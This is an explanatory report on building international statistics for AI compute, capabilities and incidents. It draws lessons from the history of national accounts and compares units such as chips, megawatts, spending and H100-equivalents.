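# International statistics on AI computing capacity, capabilities and incidents

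## What would international statistics on AI measure, and for whom?

International statistics on artificial intelligence (AI) would be figures that mean the same thing in every country that publishes them. No organisation produces a full set yet. Governments writing rules for AI mostly lack agreed figures on how much computing capacity each country has, what the strongest AI models can do, and how often AI causes harm.

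Computing capacity, or compute, means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. A statistic might be that data centres in Canada held 200,000 H100-equivalents on 31 December. (The numbers in this paragraph and the next are invented.) One H100-equivalent is the peak calculating speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

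Capability figures concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the best model available in June might repair 70 of 100 faulty programs, when the best model a year earlier repaired 40. Any such score depends partly on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and settings. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, though laws and databases differ on the exact definition. If a hospital's scan-reading software misses a tumour and the patient goes untreated, that is an incident. If a radiologist catches the mistake in time, it is an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. A health ministry can learn very little from a count of thirty such incidents in a year unless it also knows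 the exposure, which here is the number of scans the software read.

### Who wants the figures

Planners have to decide whether to build data centres at home or rent capacity elsewhere. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reduces their problem to three questions: how much AI compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. A good national count answers the first question. It helps with the third only if other countries count the same way, so that a difference between two figures reflects a difference in the world and not in definitions or methods. Statisticians call this comparability. Rough figures can be enough for planners. The World Bank uses megawatts of electrical power as a stand-in for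 capacity, and estimates that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres (the kind that rent space to customers), while low-income countries had less than 0.1%. Megawatts are a crude guide to AI chips, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

Regulators applying a legal threshold need a much narrower figure than a national total: the amount of computation used to train one company's model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.

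Officials who control chip exports want to know how many advanced chips a destination already has and who operates them. Negotiators of a treaty limiting AI would want every party's totals before agreeing on a limit, and afterwards a way to check whether each party was keeping to it.

A single national total, however good, probably wouldn't serve all of these people. A planner may care about every chip that local universities and firms can use, including rented ones abroad, whereas an export official cares about who controls the machine. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives reasons to care about where the machine is located: nearby users get faster responses, data centres bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules on equipment within its own borders.

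### What makes a statistic official

Official statistics are figures that public bodies produce under published methods and under rules of professional independence and confidentiality. These rules are set out in ten internationally agreed principles. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, European statisticians adopted the principles in 1991, the UN Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Several cover administrative matters, such as coordination between agencies within a country, but others would matter greatly for any statistics on AI.

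Principle 2 protects independence by requiring statistical agencies to choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", which include scientific principles and professional ethics. If a government has promised a million AI chips by 2028, for example, the minister who made the promise should have no say in whether chips on order count. Agencies must also publish their sources and methods (Principle 3), and they may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures (Principle 4). *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, a handbook page from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), goes further and rules out policy recommendations in statistical releases. Many organisations that now publish figures on AI would fail that test because they do so to argue for a policy.

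Principle 6 requires agencies to keep data on an individual person or company "strictly confidential" and to use it only for statistics. It explicitly covers legal persons, so a cloud company's return on its chips has the same protection as a household's census form. Confidentiality protects the accuracy of the total, because a company that expects its answer to reach the export-control office has a motive to distort it.

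Under this bargain, a firm's return can be used only for statistics. A regulator can't use it to show that the firm crossed a threshold, and an inspector can't use it to show that the firm hid chips. Principle 5 does let statistical agencies draw on administrative records, so a regulator's register of large data centres could feed the national statistics. A country that wanted both statistics and enforcement would need to collect data for each separately, and could pass firm-level records from the regulator to the statistical agency but not back.

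Confidentiality also limits what an agency can publish. If two companies own nearly all the AI chips in a country and the statistical office publishes the national total, each company can subtract its own holdings and learn its rival's. Offices normally withhold such figures, and this problem seems likely to arise often with AI compute. The OECD found the market concentrated among a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies, some of which regard the relevant data as commercially sensitive. Statisticians are not inclined to relax the rule either. At the Statistical Commission's meeting in March 2026, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Slovenia's delegate asked for controlled access and strict safeguards for individual-level data, and Cameroon's delegate, speaking for the African Group, called the risk of re-identification a major concern.

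### How wrong can a figure be?

How accurate a statistic needs to be depends on what it is used for. Suppose a statistical office reports that a country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, plus or minus 20%.

An error of this size is harmless for describing a trend. Say the same office reported 31,250 five years earlier, so that capacity apparently doubled every year. If the office errs by the same proportion both times, the error cancels and the growth rate is exactly right. If it was up to 20% too high at one end and up to 20% too low at the other, true growth over the five years was between 21-fold and 48-fold, or between 84% and 117% a year. It is hard to think of a planning decision that this difference would change. The main danger for a trend is a change in coverage, the share of what a statistic is meant to count that its sources capture. If an office starts to include a type of chip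 it used to leave out, it will report growth that never happened.

For applying a legal threshold, the error matters near the line and nowhere else. With the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the same 20% margin, a model estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold whatever the error turns out to be. Only estimates between roughly 0.83 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ leave the question open. Training compute differs between models by factors of thousands, so by chance few models would land in so narrow a band, and for those few the regulator can ask the company for its records. (Companies that want to avoid the rules will aim just below the line, of course, so the band will be more crowded than chance suggests.)

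Verification means establishing, with known confidence, whether a particular party has kept a particular commitment. Suppose the country has promised to hold no more than 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and the published figure is exactly 1,000,000. A secret stock of 200,000 would be well within the margin of error. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, the hidden chips would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about a day and a half, and about sixty times as many in three months. The published figure therefore cannot show whether the country kept its promise or has a very large undeclared fleet. It could also lead to a false accusation, because a published 1,100,000 is compatible with a true 950,000.

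The acceptable error here depends on the smallest hidden stock of chips that would matter. If that is 10,000 chips, a count of one million must be accurate to within 1%. Even that tolerance is too generous, because somebody who wants to hide chips will put them where the statisticians' coverage is worst, and a margin of error calculated for honest mistakes doesn't account for deliberate concealment. A national total would also normally come from the statistical office of the country under suspicion.

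### Who measures AI now

The best-known finding on national compute figures comes from the OECD's 2023 blueprint, which states that no country has "sufficient data" on its national AI compute capacity. The key takeaways on the blueprint's web page use the same wording, but the page's opening paragraph leaves out "sufficient", and people sometimes repeat that stronger claim. It is too strong because some data existed. Of 118 people with knowledge of AI compute who completed the OECD's survey in 2022, 27% said they measured their capacity, 22% said they used some metrics irregularly, 31% measured nothing and 20% did not know. These people came from companies, universities and public bodies, so their answers can't show how many countries had a national count.

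There were also public lists of supercomputers, but the blueprint shows why they were not sufficient. On the Top500 list of November 2022, to which owners contribute voluntarily, China led by number of machines, with 32% to the United States' 25%. By the machines' combined maximum achieved speed, the United States led with 44%, followed by Japan with 13% and China with 11%. The list also did not separate machines suited to AI from the rest. The OECD's experts offered a working definition of AI compute (stacks of hardware and software that support specialised AI workloads efficiently) but reported that nobody had defined a single unit that covers all of it. They also left open whether a foreign-owned data centre, or one abroad that a country relies on, should count as domestic.

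*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to map cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where large providers rent out AI chips. A pilot in 2023 had found 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD members hosted chips fit for training advanced models, four more hosted chips fit only for running them, and the remaining members hosted none in the public cloud. The OECD has since automated the work and now queries the public interfaces of seven providers. It grades each location by the best chip available, so a site with a single suitable server gets the same grade as a site with a hundred thousand. The OECD acknowledges that the data show which chip models are available but not how many. The data also leave out government facilities and the clusters that companies keep for their own use.

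Many governments can now look up whether anyone rents out training-grade chips on their territory, which they could not easily do in 2022. But the OECD's publications give no sign that governments now know how much compute their countries have. *The geography of AI compute* says countries treat compute as a strategic asset "without systematically tracking" it, and the OECD's page *AI Compute* still describes its expert group's task as helping policymakers establish "a basic framework" for measurement. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) likewise reported that few leaders knew what compute their countries had. Some government may well have counted the chips on its soil without publishing the result. That count would be useful to the government, but it would not be an official statistic, and other countries could not compare themselves with it.

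Outside the OECD, several kinds of organisation measure AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates chip stocks and the compute used to train individual models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test frontier models. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who gather reports of harm largely from the press. Some of this work is careful and uses published methods, and it may be enough for describing a trend. None of it is official statistics in the full sense. Research groups and volunteers cannot compel companies to answer. The institutes are public bodies, but they evaluate particular models and have no system for collecting data from companies under statistical confidentiality.

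### The position of the UN's statisticians

The UN Statistical Commission, which has 34 member countries, is the obvious body to set a common standard. It is supposed to make national statistics more comparable, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. In 2025 it adopted the latest revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for GDP. It also covers specialised subjects. At its session of 3–6 March 2026, it endorsed a global framework for statistics on disasters and an international classification of the places where people die.

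The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) contains no decision to measure AI compute, capabilities or incidents. It mentions AI only in connection with its use in health information systems, training for statisticians, and what the Commission calls AI-readiness, which concerns official figures as an input to AI. People increasingly get GDP or unemployment figures from chatbots, and Rwanda's delegate reported that AI systems can return figures that are out of date, wrong or without a clear source. The remedy under discussion is machine-readable descriptions of the data, so that AI systems can find the right figure and cite it. The Commission supported a new "city group" on this, an informal working group of statisticians named after a city, in this case Kigali.

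UN agencies have come closer to measuring AI in their work on information technology. The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, which brings together 14 international agencies, maintains a core list of more than 50 indicators on matters such as internet access and electronic waste. *Update on ITU statistics work* (Magpantay, 2025) names AI among the areas where the list needs new indicators. An expert group on household surveys at the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, is working on questions about AI use. It has recommended asking about specific activities and only about conscious use, since people cannot report on AI they don't notice. Such surveys could eventually supply part of the exposure figure that incident counts lack, though they would miss uses such as software that reads scans in a hospital. According to the ITU's *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the General Assembly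 has given the Partnership a mandate to assess the whole core list, and the assessment should be complete in 2027.

In March, the United Kingdom's delegate wanted the Kigali group to take on three topics, "readiness, adoption, and measurement", according to the automatic transcript of the first meeting (United Nations, 2026). The delegate used "measurement" to mean adapting statistics to capture the AI economy, which would still leave out dangerous capabilities and incidents. The delegate also doubted whether the new standards for national accounts, then barely a year old, fully allowed for AI's effects on the economy. The Commission kept "AI-readiness" in the group's name but asked the members to draft its terms of reference, so measurement may still be included. The group is due to report at the next session, on 23–26 February 2027.

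## How did national accounts become comparable?

National accounts are the linked tables from which statisticians derive gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. Almost every country compiles them under some version of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard. Economists now compare countries' GDP without thinking much about definitions. Making that reasonable took decades of work, and some comparisons have still been badly wrong.

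### From private estimates to a standard

People wanted to compare national incomes long before they could do it properly. William Petty, who made the first estimate for England in 1665, hoped to show that the country was a match for Holland and France. Gregory King compared the incomes of all three in 1696. *The History of National Accounting* (Bos, 1992) counts nine countries with an estimate by 1900 and 33 by 1940, but in 1933 only six governments produced one every year. Writers also disagreed about what to count. King included all services, but Adam Smith regarded soldiers, domestic servants and the professions as unproductive, and his view was influential for three quarters of a century.

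In 1939 the League of Nations asked for guidelines that would make the figures comparable. The war delayed the work, but it also meant that governments urgently needed national accounts to work out how much of the economy they could turn over to fighting without causing shortages and inflation. In 1941, at John Maynard Keynes's urging, Richard Stone and James Meade prepared estimates of Britain's national income and expenditure that fitted into a set of balancing tables. British, American and Canadian representatives met in September 1944 to agree on terms and on how to treat disputed items, and the United States and Canada then revised their accounts to bring them closer to Britain's. The United Nations published the delayed report in 1947. Most of it was an appendix by Stone, which Bos considers the first fully worked-out system of national accounts.

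Stone had designed that system for an advanced industrial economy, and most countries couldn't compile it. The organisation of European governments that was planning the use of Marshall aid needed something it could use at once, so Stone directed work on a much simpler version, published in 1951. It had only three sectors (government, enterprises and households) with two accounts each. The first SNA proper followed in 1953, also under Stone. According to the United Nations' *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts*, it had six standard accounts and twelve standard tables, and most countries could apply its concepts. It also counted more of the production that is never sold, which matters a great deal in places where families eat the food they grow.

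Each later version addressed a weakness in the one before it. The accounts of the 1950s gave totals but did not show how industries depended on one another, or how much of a rise in GDP was only a rise in prices. The 1968 SNA added input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and tables in constant prices. By then several international standards overlapped, and the same transaction could be defined in two ways. The 1993 version brought the standards much closer together. It also treated software as an investment, and the 2008 version did the same for research and development, which earlier accounts had treated as a running cost. Bos compared the first three generations of guidelines in 1992 and found that the basic concepts had changed surprisingly little.

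### The Soviet alternative

For much of this period, the Soviet Union and later its allies used a second standard, the Material Product System (MPS), which counted only "material" production, such as farming, mining, manufacturing and the transport of goods. It left out most services, including health care, education and defence. Comecon, the economic organisation of the Soviet bloc, adopted the MPS as a common system in 1969. In 1971 the UN accepted that centrally planned countries would report using the MPS, and sent them questionnaires based on its definitions.

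Suppose two countries each produce 1,000 under the System of National Accounts (SNA), but services that the Material Product System (MPS) leaves out make up 300 of the first country's output and 500 of the second's. Under the MPS, the first country produces 700 and the second 500, so the second looks 29% smaller even though the two are equal under the SNA. A fixed conversion factor can't correct this, because the right correction depends on the size of each country's service sector, which a statistical office that follows the MPS has less reason to measure.

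The MPS was coherent and in some respects covered more than the 1968 SNA, since it included balance sheets for national wealth and employment. Two competent statistical offices can therefore produce figures that are not comparable if they use different systems. The drafters of the 1968 SNA tried hard to bring the two systems closer, but the division lasted until the communist governments fell. By 1992 many of the formerly planned economies had decided to switch to the SNA.

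### What to count, and where

The production boundary is the rule for what counts as production. The SNA's boundary excludes unpaid housework and childcare but includes the housing that homeowners provide to themselves, which statisticians value at roughly the rent the home would fetch. Without this imputed rent, GDP would fall whenever tenants bought their flats, and a country of homeowners would seem poorer than a country of tenants with identical houses.

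The exclusion of housework is harder to defend. If a father takes a job and pays a nursery to look after his daughter, GDP rises by his wage and the nursery's fees, even though the child receives about as much care as before. A country where families do more for themselves has a lower GDP for the same reason. GDP figures are still comparable in the narrow sense if all countries exclude the same activities. Whether GDP is suitable for a particular question is a separate matter, and national accountants have fought to keep it that way. George Jaszi of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whom Bos quotes, once defied a Secretary of Commerce who wanted the bureau to produce a measure of welfare, and considered this one of his main contributions.

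Under the residence rule, production counts towards the GDP of the country where the producer is resident. A person or company is resident where its centre of economic interest lies, in practice usually the country where it has lived or operated for at least a year. Nationality and ownership don't matter. A Korean company's car factory in Poland therefore adds to Poland's GDP, while the profit that goes to the owner adds to Korea's national income. Every producer has exactly one country of residence, so in principle the world's GDPs add up without gaps or double counting.

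Statisticians need a convention for businesses that have almost no physical presence. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), the joint body of five international organisations that maintains the standard, treats offshore banks as residents of the country where they are incorporated or registered. It also recommends that countries divide their corporations into foreign-controlled, public and national private ones, where control means the "ability to determine general corporate policy". A statistical office that follows both rules can publish one total for everything on its territory and show how much of it foreigners control. AI chips will need a similar rule, but it will be harder to design because the people who use a chip are often in a third country.

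Comparisons require common classifications. Colin Clark, who made pioneering estimates of Britain's national income, complained in 1932 that the country's various employment statistics used different ones. You can't calculate output per worker in an industry if one office counts repair shops as part of it and another does not. Statisticians also had to decide whether to classify workplaces or whole companies. A brewing company that owns pubs has workplaces in two industries but borrows money as a single firm. The 1968 SNA therefore classified workplaces for the analysis of production and whole companies for the analysis of finance.

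### Accounts that must balance

Definitions tell honest statisticians what to count, but they don't reveal what the statisticians have missed. The SNA has a device for that as well. Whatever an economy obtains of a product must go somewhere, so for each product:

domestic output + imports = use by producers + household consumption + investment + exports

(For simplicity, this leaves out government, taxes and transport costs.) The idea predates the SNA by two centuries. In *Three centuries of macro-economic statistics*, Bos (2011) rearranges a 1758 diagram by the French economist François Quesnay into a table in which the supply and use of farm products both equal 5.

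A supply-and-use table applies the equation to every product at once. Imagine an economy that makes only steel and bicycles. Its steelworks buy nothing from other firms, and its bicycle makers buy only steel. The country really imports 40 million dollars' worth of steel, but the customs office has lost the papers for 25 million of it. The statisticians get the following table, in millions of dollars:

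| Product | Domestic output | Recorded imports | Total supply | Used by producers | Bought by households | Exports | Total use | Supply minus use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 60 | 15 | 75 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 | −25 |
| Bicycles | 150 | 30 | 180 | 0 | 130 | 50 | 180 | 0 |

Firms seem to have used or exported 25 million more steel than there was. The same error appears in GDP. Adding up each industry's output minus its purchases gives 60 from steel and 150 − 80 = 70 from bicycles, or 130 in total. Adding up spending gives 130 from households, plus 70 of exports, minus 45 of recorded imports, or 155 in total. The two totals must be equal, and the table shows that the error is in the steel row.

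It does not show which number in the row is wrong. The steelworks may have under-reported their output, or the bicycle makers may have overstated their purchases. The statisticians have to go back to the sources, and an obvious next step is to ask the exporting country how much steel it shipped. For this reason, Peter van de Ven's course notes on national accounts describe the framework as a "rigorous quality check" on economic data (van de Ven, 2022). Much of a national accountant's work is tracking down such gaps.

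Balancing the table can reveal a transaction that one party recorded and the other did not, but it can't reveal one that everybody left out. If a smuggler brings in steel worth 25 million and sells it to a workshop that reports neither the purchase nor the bicycles it makes, both sides of the steel row are too low by the same amount, and the table still balances.

Partner countries' figures don't always agree either, even where statistical offices are good. The ECB's *ESCB ESS quality assessment report on statistics underlying the MIP* (2024) lists as a continuing concern that EU countries and their partners record different figures for the same cross-border flows, though the offices do know that these errors exist.

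### Comparing countries with different prices

Accounts compiled under the same rules are still in different currencies, and exchange rates are a poor way to convert them. For example, two hypothetical countries produce only rice and haircuts. Country A uses dollars, country B uses pesos, and a dollar buys 10 pesos.

| | Price in A | Price in B | Quantity in A | Quantity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
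| Rice (kg) | $2 | 20 pesos | 100 | 100 |
| Haircuts | $20 | 50 pesos | 50 | 20 |

Country A's GDP is $1,200 and country B's is 3,000 pesos, or $300 at the exchange rate. This conversion understates the size of B's economy, making it a quarter of A's even though B produces as much rice as A and 40% as many haircuts. The exchange rate reflects the price of rice, which merchants can ship abroad, but not the low price of haircuts in B.

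A purchasing power parity (PPP) is the number of pesos needed to buy what one dollar buys. B's output costs 3,000 pesos at home and would cost $600 at A's prices, so the PPP for that basket is 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5 pesos to the dollar. A's output costs $1,200 at home and would cost 4,500 pesos in B, which gives a PPP of 3.75. Neither basket is a better choice than the other. A common compromise is the geometric mean, about 4.33, which puts B's GDP at roughly $693, or 58% of A's. Depending on the basket, the answer could have been anywhere from 50% to 67%, even with every price and quantity measured exactly.

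Clark published the first comparison of real income across many countries in 1940, and organisations of European governments continued the work in the 1950s. In 1968 the UN launched what is now the International Comparison Program (ICP), which collects prices for the same goods and services in many countries. This is difficult because a product must be similar enough in two countries to compare and also typical of what people buy in both.

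The ICP's 2005 round showed how inaccurate a PPP estimate can be. When the World Bank released the results at the end of 2007, it cut its estimate of China's 2005 GDP by 40%, from about $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion. The whole cut came from a change in the PPP, from about 2.1 yuan to the dollar to about 3.4. The old PPP was based on a comparison of Chinese and American prices in 1986, which researchers had carried forward for almost twenty years using each country's inflation. China took part in an ICP price survey for the first time in the 2005 round, and its prices turned out to be much higher than the extrapolation implied, so the same number of yuan bought less than previously assumed.

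The new figure also had problems. The surveyors collected Chinese prices only in eleven cities and their surrounding areas, although most people still lived in the countryside, where many things were cheaper. The next round, for 2011, moved China's GDP back up, to nearly a fifth above the level projected from the 2005 results. The economists Angus Deaton and Bettina Aten later attributed much of the difference between the two rounds to how the 2005 round had linked prices in Asia to those in the rest of the world. GDP figures for one of the world's largest economies were therefore off by a very large margin for years, even though the definition of GDP was not in dispute.

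### Voluntary and compulsory standards

Nobody can compel a country to follow the System of National Accounts (SNA). For this reason, the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts avoids the word "mandatory" and calls the tables it wants from every country "standard". According to Klyuev and Tebrake, two International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials, in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, the Statistical Commission approved the 2025 version unanimously. But in its June 2025 resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025*, the UN Economic and Social Council said only that states should "consider" the 2025 version as the international standard.

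Bos gives several reasons why countries follow the guidelines. Leading experts wrote them, and developing an alternative is expensive. A country that departs from them can't compare itself with others. Many countries also built their accounts with help from the UN, the OECD or a more experienced statistical office, which introduced them to the standard. Finally, a country's contribution to the UN budget depends on its national income, so every member has a financial reason to want the others to calculate theirs properly.

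These incentives have produced wide but slow adoption. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) gives a full count up to July 2023. By then, fifteen years after the 2008 SNA, 126 of the UN's 193 members had submitted accounts compiled under it. Another 62 had used only the 1993 version, and five had used neither. North Korea and Eritrea had never returned the UN's questionnaire. Countries that adopt the standard don't always compile all of it. Only 94 countries supplied all seven tables of the UN's minimum set, and about 110 produced quarterly accounts.

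The number of countries without the 2008 standard has probably fallen since, but in March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission was still asking for technical and financial help for those that rem

ained. India's delegate said at the same meeting that many developing countries lacked the resources and data to implement the 2008 version fully, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *(3rd meeting) Statistical Commission, 57th Session*. Poorer countries also have less say in what the standard contains. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Доклад Межсекретариатской рабочей группы по национальным счетам* (2024), the Russian edition of its report to the Commission, records that 31 national statistical offices commented on the complete draft of the 2025 text, of which 13 were in Europe, 13 in Asia, four in the Americas and one in Africa.

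A 2013 regulation made the European System of Accounts (ESA 2010), which closely follows the 2008 SNA, compulsory in the European Union. Statistics Poland's *Quarterly national accounts of gross domestic product 2020-2024* (2025) cites this regulation as the basis for its figures. The EU has a strong motive to enforce the rules because member states contribute to the common budget partly in proportion to their gross national income. If one country understates its income, the others pay more. The EU therefore checks the calculations regularly, and the *GNI summary report on quality 2024* (2025) lists every revision that changes a country's income by more than 0.1% in any year.

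Even in the EU, some countries had temporary exemptions from parts of ESA 2010 until 2020, and the European Commission funded improvements through grants, according to a text published by EU Monitor. Every developed economy, inside or outside the EU, has reported accounts under the 1993 or 2008 SNA. Canada and Japan did so without a European regulation, so EU law cannot be the only reason for comparable accounts. The countries that lag are mostly poor. EU law seems to add a detailed check on the figures and a deadline.

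The timetable for the 2025 SNA looks similar. In *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, Harper and Bese Goksu (2025) set a target of 2029–2030 for all countries and expect EU members to begin publishing on the new basis in 2029. Countries that have not reached the 2008 standard are supposed to adopt it first, although the two transitions may overlap.

### AI in the 2025 SNA

The 2025 revision is the first to mention AI explicitly. The new list of assets, published with the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts' background document, includes AI systems as a separate line under computer software. A company that trains a model for its own use is therefore investing, just like a company that writes its own accounting program. Data also become a produced asset for the first time, and statisticians will generally value them by adding up their production costs. This may raise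 measured GDP noticeably in some countries.

The standard clarifies how existing concepts apply to cloud computing and adds no new ones. A firm that pays a monthly subscription for software is buying a service, while a long-term licence for software that runs in someone else's data centre is more likely to be an asset of the firm that holds the licence. The drafters promised guidance on how to record cloud services that cross borders and equipment that data-centre operators build for themselves. They left some of the problems of measuring cross-border services to future research. Large providers have data centres and customers around the world, so it is often unclear what each country is exporting and to which others. Practical handbooks on AI and cloud computing were not yet available when the Commission approved the standard.

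All of this measures AI in money. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training a model for internal use, and one model turns out far more capable than the other. No one has bought either model, so there is no market price, and statisticians usually value software of this kind at cost. Both models therefore enter the accounts at about $1 billion. The core accounts also still have no value for free digital products as such, including models that developers give away, although the drafters recommend that countries estimate one in separate tables.

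National accounts don't list chips separately, but group them under information and communication equipment with laptops, routers and office printers. A country could spend $10 billion on AI chips or on ordinary computers, and the published total would be the same. Even a separate line for spending on chips wouldn't show how many were bought, because prices differ between buyers and change from year to year. The accounts either omit harms from AI or count their consequences as output. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour and the patient later needs a longer course of treatment, the extra treatment adds to GDP.

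None of this is a defect in an economic standard, and Klyuev and Tebrake note that the new SNA also recommends separate indicators on AI and cloud computing. But even the economic part is unsettled. In March 2026 Germany's delegate asked for more research into how to value data and software, arguing that the proposed approach often fails to keep up with rapid technological change.

### The conditions that AI statistics would need

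National accounts became comparable partly because governments wanted something from them. They needed to finance a war, then to plan Marshall aid, and later to divide the costs of the UN and the EU. A government that reported its AI chips today would get very little in return, and it might give away information of military or commercial value. (Money isn't a perfect incentive, of course. A country that pays according to its income also has a reason to report a low one.)

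Compilers of GDP could also use existing records. Firms have to file tax returns, importers have to declare their goods, and companies in most countries must answer the statistical office's surveys. Statistical offices mostly receive no comparable reports on AI chips, test results or incidents. A government could require such reports by law, which would cost much less than building national accounts from nothing.

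Speed is a bigger obstacle. Seventeen years passed between the last two versions of the SNA, and most countries will need another four or five to implement the newest one. Economists can tolerate this because much of what they measure changes slowly. A standard for testing AI models that took as long would describe models that nobody used any more. To speed up its own revisions, the Commission in 2020 backed a continuous cycle in which countries try out new guidance with experimental estimates before it enters the standard. An AI standard would need a similar process from the start. It could also begin with a few countries, as national accounts did in 1944, provided those countries had most of the chips. If the United States and China each built their own standard, the two could coexist for a long time, as the SNA and the MPS did.

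More law or money would not supply the remaining two conditions. One is a common unit. Statisticians can add up the value of steel and haircuts because people pay for both. Computing capacity has a candidate unit, the number of calculations a chip can perform. Capability has no such unit, since repairing 70 of 100 faulty programs can't be meaningfully added to answering 70 of 100 chemistry questions. Incidents such as a wrongful arrest and a missed tumour can be counted, but there is no unit for adding up their harm.

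The other is an identity that exposes errors. Chips have one in principle, because every chip that a factory has made must be in use, in storage, in transit or scrapped, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. An undercount in one country could therefore appear as a gap between the manufacturers' sales and the buyers' reports. Capability scores and incident counts have no similar check, so if a hospital never reports the missed tumour, no mismatch with other statistics will reveal the omission.

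## In what unit should computing capacity be counted, and to which country?

To compare their computing capacity, two countries have to agree on a unit and on which country each chip counts toward. Either choice can change the comparison by a factor of two or more, even if every count is accurate.

### Chips, watts and dollars

The simplest unit is the chip. A count of chips needs no formula, and an inspector can check it by opening the racks. But chips differ widely in speed, and it isn't obvious what counts as one chip. Each package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he spoke of 6 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025. The research group Epoch AI counts packages, so it puts the same shipments at 3 million.

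Electrical power is easier to find out, because every large data centre needs a grid connection. But a figure in megawatts may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole building with its cooling. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1,370 watts once everything around the chip is included. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), this most likely refers to computing equipment and implies about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, the total would be just over 1 million. Many data centres also run ordinary servers, so not all their power goes to AI. The OECD cites a Google study in which machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy in each year from 2019 to 2021.

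National accounts already record spending, but it is the worst guide to computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip in 2025 bought about 18 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. Part of that gap arises because Google pays close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Performance per dollar has also been rising by about 49% a year, so a country with constant annual spending would buy about 50% more computing power each year.

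The table below converts three possible national reports into H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's figures for the H100 and the newer GB200. Power covers computing equipment only, and prices are from 2025.

| What the country reports | If every chip is an H100 | If every chip is a GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 253,000 |
| 100 megawatts | 69,000 | 121,000 |
| $1 billion spent on chips | 38,000 | 68,000 |

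Power and money are still useful evidence if we know roughly which chips are involved. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its spending on cloud computing, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 the estimates were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. A statistical office could use both methods to check a count of chips, and would have good reason to investigate a gap as large as the one for 2024.

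### The H100-equivalent

Peak speed, the number of operations per second that a chip can perform according to its specifications, gets closer to what people want to know. The figures are so large that they mean little to most readers, and for this reason Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses them as multiples of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

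The bits are the memory a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the chip calculates faster but makes larger rounding errors. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which can be twice as high because the chip skips some multiplications by zero, so a standard has to specify which speed to use. The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

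Some chips have no 8-bit mode, and for those Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit speed. Imagine a chip of this kind that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, exactly as many as an H100 does at 16 bits. A country owns 100,000 of them. Under Epoch AI's formula:

100,000 × (989 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 50,000 H100-equivalents

If statisticians compare both chips at 16 bits instead:

100,000 × (989 ÷ 989) = 100,000 H100-equivalents

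The fleet doubles when it is counted at 16 bits instead of 8, although the country has bought no new chips. Both counts are defensible. A developer who works with 8-bit numbers gets half as much out of the hypothetical chip as out of an H100, because the chip has to process them at its 16-bit speed. A developer who needs 16-bit accuracy gets the same from either chip. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that leading companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models.

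American export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and almost the same at 16. The invented chip scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so under TPP it counts as a full H100. The two measures agree for most real chips, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

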